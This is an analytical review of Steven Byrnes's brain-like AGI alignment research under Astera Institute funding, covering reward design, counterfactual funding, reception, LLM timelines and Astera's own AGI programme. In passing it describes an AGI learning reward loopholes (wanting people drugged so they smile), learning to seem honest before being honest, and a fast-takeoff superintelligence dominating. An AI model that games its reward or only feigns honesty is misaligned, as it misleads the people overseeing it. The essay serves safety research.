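Over-sculpting means the reward keeps correcting the AGI's desires until they match the reward function, including its loopholes. An AGI rewarded when people smile might at first learn to be helpful, but if the updates continued after the invention of a drug that makes people smile, it would learn to want everyone drugged. Under-sculpting means the reward stops correcting the desires too early. A child bitten by a dog may avoid all dogs and so never have the good experiences that would correct the fear. An AGI with a planted desire could have a similar problem, because its concepts would change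 while the desire stayed the same.

Byrnes used to reject one plan because of the first danger, switch to the other plan, and then reject that one because of the second danger. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he accepts both dangers as unavoidable and says that, if forced to choose, he would mostly let the AI's desires keep updating, as people's do. He also says he was wrong to associate under-sculpting with kindness, and now thinks that by itself it produces phobias and caution. Kindness requires a reward that responds to the right thing, such as the belief that someone else is happy. By July 2026 he was much more pessimistic about planting desires than about using social instincts.

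### A disagreeable nerd

In the *Notes*, Byrnes also changed what he would want the AGI to do. He assumes that one group already has a ruthless brain-like AGI and that many others will have one within a year or two. A safe AGI that cured cancer would not stop another group from building a dangerous one. His favourite option is what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would read everything, work out how to protect the world from a rogue superintelligence, and tell people what it found, even if they did not want to hear it.

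Byrnes sees two ways to make an AGI proud of its honesty, and illustrates them with a wine lover called Bob. Bob might become a proud connoisseur because people he admires love wine. Or he might start by enjoying wine, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud of being like them. An AGI that started from admiration would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because approval depends on how it comes across. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from enjoyment. Developers would make confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, and Approval Reward would turn this into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks he became scrupulous about honesty this way.

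Developers could detect faces and voices with ordinary machine learning. The AGI could learn about people by watching videos, and then talk to chosen people who would praise good answers. The hardest part would be finding the AGI's concepts for human emotions and connecting them to the reward function. Byrnes leans towards searching for them inside the trained system, but says this would be easier with a full model of human emotions, which nobody has. He is also unsure how enjoyment turns into pride. He suspects that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others interfere with each other, but he has not worked out how.

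Even if all of this worked, people might ignore the AGI's advice. Byrnes raised this objection to the cautious AI and accepts that it also applies to his own plan. The AGI could earn trust by first making good forecasts or solving mathematical problems, but he does not expect that to be enough. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, and prefers it only because the alternatives look worse.

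### Plans and results

For 2026, Byrnes planned to work out what social instincts would do in an AGI, and the *Notes* are a serious attempt at that. He also hoped to make progress on writing pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and on deciding which parts researchers could test in advance. The *Notes* contain no pseudocode, and he describes them as very far from a finished plan with a test for each assumption. The list of his posts has 19 entries from January to August 2026, on subjects from AI motivation to sunlight and skin cancer.

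Byrnes opened his 4 December 2026 review with a joke that groups reliably helpful ways to reduce AI risk with mythical animals.

Byrnes has not tested either type of plan in code. Programs have exploited loopholes in games, and detectors for faces and speech already exist, but his compassion / spite circuit is still a hypothesis about the brain. No one can test the complete design yet because brain-like AGI does not exist. Smaller experiments might show whether this kind of reward can produce concern for others in a simple agent, but not whether that concern would survive in a superintelligence.

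In July, Byrnes decided that his next project would be to study why people's personalities differ. He believes much of the variation comes from innate drives being stronger in some people than in others. If he could link particular drives to particular adult personalities, AI developers would have some guidance on how strong to make each reward.

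## How the work was received and what the funding added

Astera's money added little if Byrnes would have done the same research without it, however good the research is. It also added little if nobody uses the results or if brain-like AGI is never built. Astera is also trying to build brain-like AGI itself, which could do more harm than Byrnes's work does good.

### Would Byrnes have done the work anyway?

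Suppose that without Astera, there was a 60% chance that another funder would have paid Byrnes to work full-time in a given year, and that otherwise he would have taken a day job and done a quarter as much research in his spare time. He would then have done 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 of a year's research on average, so Astera's funding added 0.3 of a year. There would also have been a 60% chance that it freed another funder's money for a different project.

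These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence for better ones. Byrnes does not say in his 2025 review what he would have done without Astera. He had already researched AGI safety as a hobby for about two years, so he probably would not have stopped altogether. He also finished his introductory series in the months between his first grant and Astera's support, when he had no publicly known funder.

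Other funders were looking for people like Byrnes in 2022. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, which backs work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Its *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (2023) includes notes that Linch Zhang, a grant assessor for the fund, wrote in March 2022, about when Byrnes's first grant ran out. Zhang had recommended $200,000 to pay three people for four months to build a forecasting platform, partly as an investment in the people. By then, Byrnes could show such a funder a year of full-time research and most of a well-read series.

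Funding for AI safety became harder to find in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the field lost a large new funder. Another funder could plausibly have covered Byrnes's first year at Astera, but several years of secure support with complete freedom over what to study would have been harder to replace. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Astera as the only funder of research on brain-like AGI safety. This is weak evidence that nobody else would have paid, because other funders had no reason to support someone who already had a salary.

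### Who uses the work

In an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gave the fullest public endorsement of Byrnes's ideas. He calls Byrnes's model a "remarkable synthesis" of neuroscience. In his view, AI researchers have largely worked out how to design networks and make them learn, but have barely explored which training signals to give them. He thinks they could learn about those signals from the brain, and that Byrnes has offered new insight into how the brain trains itself.

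Marblestone adds some evidence for the model. If the Steering Subsystem holds many separate innate drives, it should need many specialized parts, while a general learning system should need fewer. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Young songbirds show that a reward can depend on something learned. They memorize an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each note they sing matches it. When a bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it stops correcting itself.

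These findings fit Byrnes's model, but they also fit other models. The hypothalamus also controls temperature, thirst and hormones, so most neuroscientists would expect it to contain many kinds of cell. Marblestone himself describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing it properly would take huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

Marblestone isn't a fully independent judge, because Byrnes names him among his "collaborators and test-readers". But he also had his own reasons to find the model attractive, since he had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals. The larger problem for Astera's case is that most of the essay concerns the two subsystems and the thought assessors, which Byrnes described before Astera began paying him. One exception is Byrnes's 2023 theory that innate circuits trigger laughter when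 an animal detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or play-fighting.

Arb Research gives brain-like AGI safety its own entry among the approaches it surveys. It estimates that one to five people work on it full-time and that more than 500 work on adjusting the outputs of current models. Byrnes is the only researcher it names for the approach, but it also lists papers and posts by other people. One is by Seth Herd, Byrnes's coworker. The title of another, Andreas Stuhlmüller's *Against RL*, suggests a different plan from writing a better reward function. A third, by Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead, is about emotion and alignment. These works share a subject with Byrnes's, but the entry doesn't show that they built on his. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, so inclusion is a weak endorsement. The entry links to one critic, Tsvi BT.

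Byrnes has reached audiences outside the forums. The Future of Life Institute featured him in a podcast episode of more than an hour, and Foresight Institute's page *Steven Byrnes* links to a recorded talk on the challenges of brain-like AGI. He met a couple of people who had printed out his whole introductory series. Academic citations are a poor measure of his influence so far, because the series only became easy to cite in 2025.

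Similar ideas are appearing in neuroscience. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) argues that AI safety should learn from how a small set of wants controls a much larger cognitive system in the brain. The name of its illustration file suggests that the author is Tony Zador, whose 2019 paper Byrnes criticized. If so, a prominent neuroscientist has reached a position close to Byrnes's, though he could have done so independently, since the idea that innate drives direct learning is much older than Byrnes's work.

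LessWrong scores show what users enjoy reading, which is not always what matters most to the research. Of the posts Byrnes published between December 2025 and August 2026, the highest-scoring, with 382 points, was a six-minute read on how LLMs could become misaligned. The *Notes* on giving an AGI human-like social drives, which took him four months, got 74. They are a 42-minute read on a specialized subject, so the low score is weak evidence about their quality. Neither score shows whether a reader checked the argument or changed their research because of it.

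The evidence that people read and respect Byrnes is much stronger than the evidence that they build on his work. This might not worry him, because he is writing for the future developers of brain-like AGI, but it means nobody can yet judge the work by its effects.

### Will large language models get there first?

Marblestone accepts that if LLMs can become AGI, Byrnes's model "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety". Byrnes expects LLMs to become increasingly impressive tools but to level off before they amount to "a new intelligent species". He thinks human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is more powerful than LLMs and which nobody yet understands. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argued that once someone discovers or reinvents this algorithm, AI will improve very fast and a single superintelligence will probably dominate, which would leave little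 time to start alignment research after the discovery.

One of his reasons is that an LLM's knowledge is fixed once training ends, whereas people keep learning throughout their lives. Byrnes disagrees with the many AI researchers who think that a large enough model can manage without continual learning, or that developers can add it. He titled his March 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He sees limits in imitation, and in July he argued that LLMs still get most of their power from imitating human text rather than from reinforcement learning.

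Herd, Byrnes's coworker, seems to be one of those who disagree. *My research agenda and work*, which is probably by Herd, predicts that developers will add continuous learning and better self-management to LLMs, and calls this the most likely route to an AI capable of taking control of the future. But it accepts that Byrnes's kind of AI could overtake LLMs if LLMs turn out to have built-in limitations. So Herd probably thinks Byrnes is preparing for a less likely scenario that is still worth taking seriously.

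The AI results of 2026 have made an early plateau less plausible. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced in September that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally agreed. Both were talking about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is unrelated to the Astera Institute. Neither defined AGI.

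ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next. These scores are strong evidence that an LLM can learn how a new environment works while exploring it. They don't rule out a narrower form of Byrnes's claim, because the test does not show whether a model can build up new expertise over months or years, as a person does in a new profession.

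Mathematics poses a similar challenge, since LLMs have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis calls the result "conceptually stale" and finds it telling that LLMs solved such a big problem before producing even a small conceptual insight. Ruthenis thinks companies can make LLMs better at original work by hiring scientists to teach them research taste, but only as fast as they can collect this kind of data. Byrnes could use this argument, but it is a much weaker claim than saying LLMs can't do important research. If LLMs can solve problems of this size with existing concepts, they may also be able to do much of the work of inventing a better kind of AI.

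Byrnes has not changed his mind. In December 2025 he joked that LLMs hadn't plateaued yet, "But any day now, right?" A year later, he still described the brain's algorithm as more powerful than LLMs. His prediction is hard to refute because he defines AGI so strictly that only an AI able to run the world without people could prove him wrong. He uses this definition because that is the kind of AI he fears. But the prediction could remain technically correct while LLMs transform most of the economy and cause serious dangers of their own.

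Some of Byrnes's work could matter even if he is wrong about LLMs. If more of LLMs' ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning, his arguments about ruthless reward-seeking agents would apply to them too. LLMs might also invent brain-like AGI themselves, and someone would still have to choose its reward function. But LLMs that could do that might also be able to redo years of his research in a few weeks. That would make the research less valuable to do now, unless developers were too rushed to have the LLMs redo it.

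### Preparing for an unlikely scenario

Byrnes also argues that the field should hedge its bets because so few people are preparing for brain-like AGI. This argument does not depend on his forecast.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every doubling of the number of researchers on a problem brings the same amount of progress. The value of adding one more is then proportional to *p*/*n*, where *p* is the chance that the scenario happens and *n* is the number already working on it. Take Arb Research's upper estimate of five people for brain-like AGI and its figure of 500 for adjusting current models, and suppose there is only a 10% chance that AGI will be brain-like:

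- Brain-like AGI: 0.10 / 5 = 0.02
- LLMs: 0.90 / 500 = 0.0018

An extra researcher on brain-like AGI would be worth about eleven times as much. The two would be equally valuable only if the chance of brain-like AGI fell to about 1%.

The calculation assumes that progress is equally easy on both problems, which is probably false. LLM researchers can run experiments on the systems they worry about, while Byrnes has to reason about one that does not exist. He compared his alignment research in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud, and he expects the plan he published in July 2026 to fail. If a year of his work produced less than an eleventh of the progress of a year of work on LLMs, the advantage would disappear. The problem's neglect is therefore a good reason to pay a few people to work on brain-like AGI, but it does not show that they will make progress.

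### Astera's attempt to build brain-like AGI

Astera is trying to build the type of AI that Byrnes hopes nobody will build soon. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed more than $1 billion over the next decade to this work. George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Numenta, Jeff Hawkins's company, where he helped develop a theory of how the neocortex learns. Two months earlier, Astera (2025) had announced more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain represents faces and objects. The two sums may overlap. Tsao's team will record brain activity on a large scale and then try to create perceptions by writing patterns of activity into the brain. Astera hopes the results will provide "a new framework for AGI".

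At $100 million a year, the AGI programme would cost at least 450 times the likely upper limit on Byrnes's salary. It is also looking for what he considers the missing piece. Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists research questions including how an agent can keep learning from experience, how it can plan, and what the structure of the neocortex reveals about efficient learning. If Byrnes is right that the cortex's algorithm leads quickly to superintelligence, answering these questions before anyone has a safe reward function would be a disaster.

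Astera acknowledges the danger in *Charting a path in a world with thinking machines*, which warns of "a real risk that it could destroy what humans care about". Its answer, already given on its older *AGI Program* page, is that some routes to AGI are probably safer than others. If researchers found that one brain-like design was much safer or more dangerous than the alternatives, they could steer the field towards a better one. McCaleb adds that systems based on biological principles might be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive".

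The first argument is reasonable, but researchers may have to develop a design quite far before they discover that it is dangerous, and by then other people could copy it. Byrnes's own work undermines the second argument, because an AI that copied only the cortex's methods would lack the drives behind kindness.

Astera's openness makes this problem worse. McCaleb writes that work across the field serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away", and Tsao's programme will share its research outside journals to make it faster and more open. Astera also promises to weigh the risks before it releases code or results, but it has not published a rule for deciding what to hold back. Byrnes is more cautious than Astera about what he shares, and keeps his guess about what LLMs lack to himself.

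Byrnes is also a small part of Astera's safety work. Astera calls Simplex its "largest effort" on AI safety, on a page that does not mention Byrnes. Simplex studies the geometric patterns in which neural networks store information, and wants to use them to build tools for understanding the most advanced AI systems. Arb Research lists Astera as one of several funders of research like Simplex's, which employs an estimated 10 to 50 people. Astera's money may therefore make more difference to Byrnes's field than to Simplex's, even though Astera spends less on it.

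Andrew Keenan Richardson, a researcher at Astera, cited Byrnes's alignment work there when defending the institute against a critic called Nathan, who had written on LessWrong about a conversation between them. Richardson replied that Nathan had badly misrepresented five minutes of talk at the end of a job interview. He said that Astera published its code but was considering keeping future code private for safety reasons, and that it was not working on the security measures Nathan had suggested. Byrnes did work on alignment at Astera, but that did not answer the complaint about security, and his research would not make Astera's own systems safer unless the people building them used it.

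Astera started its AGI research programme when it was founded in 2020, two years before it hired Byrnes, and would almost certainly have continued it without him. The programme's risks are a reason to worry about Astera, but they count against the decision to fund Byrnes only if he makes them worse. He could do so by making Astera look safer than it is, which might help it recruit people who would otherwise stay away. Richardson's comment shows how this could happen, though one comment is not evidence that it has. Byrnes could also reduce the risks if George's team listened to him.

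There is little sign of that so far. *What is Obelisk's research agenda?* describes Astera's earlier AGI team, Obelisk, as exploring "Controlled AGI" and "Social-instinct AGI", Byrnes's names for his two types of plan. But neither term appears in Astera's own descriptions of the team's research, so the writer may have confused Byrnes's agenda with Obelisk's. Byrnes posted his 2025 review the day after Astera announced Tsao's programme, but did not mention the programme or Astera's AGI research.

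Astera lets its fellows talk about the dangers of AI. Nielsen gave a talk at Astera in January on the risks of superintelligence, and published it in *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026). The talk begins with Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test that yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. Astera announced George's appointment four weeks after the talk.

Byrnes's research would be useful to George's team. The team's list of questions includes how an agent can work out which of its actions earned a reward, but not which rewards to give the agent. Byrnes has spent years on that second question.
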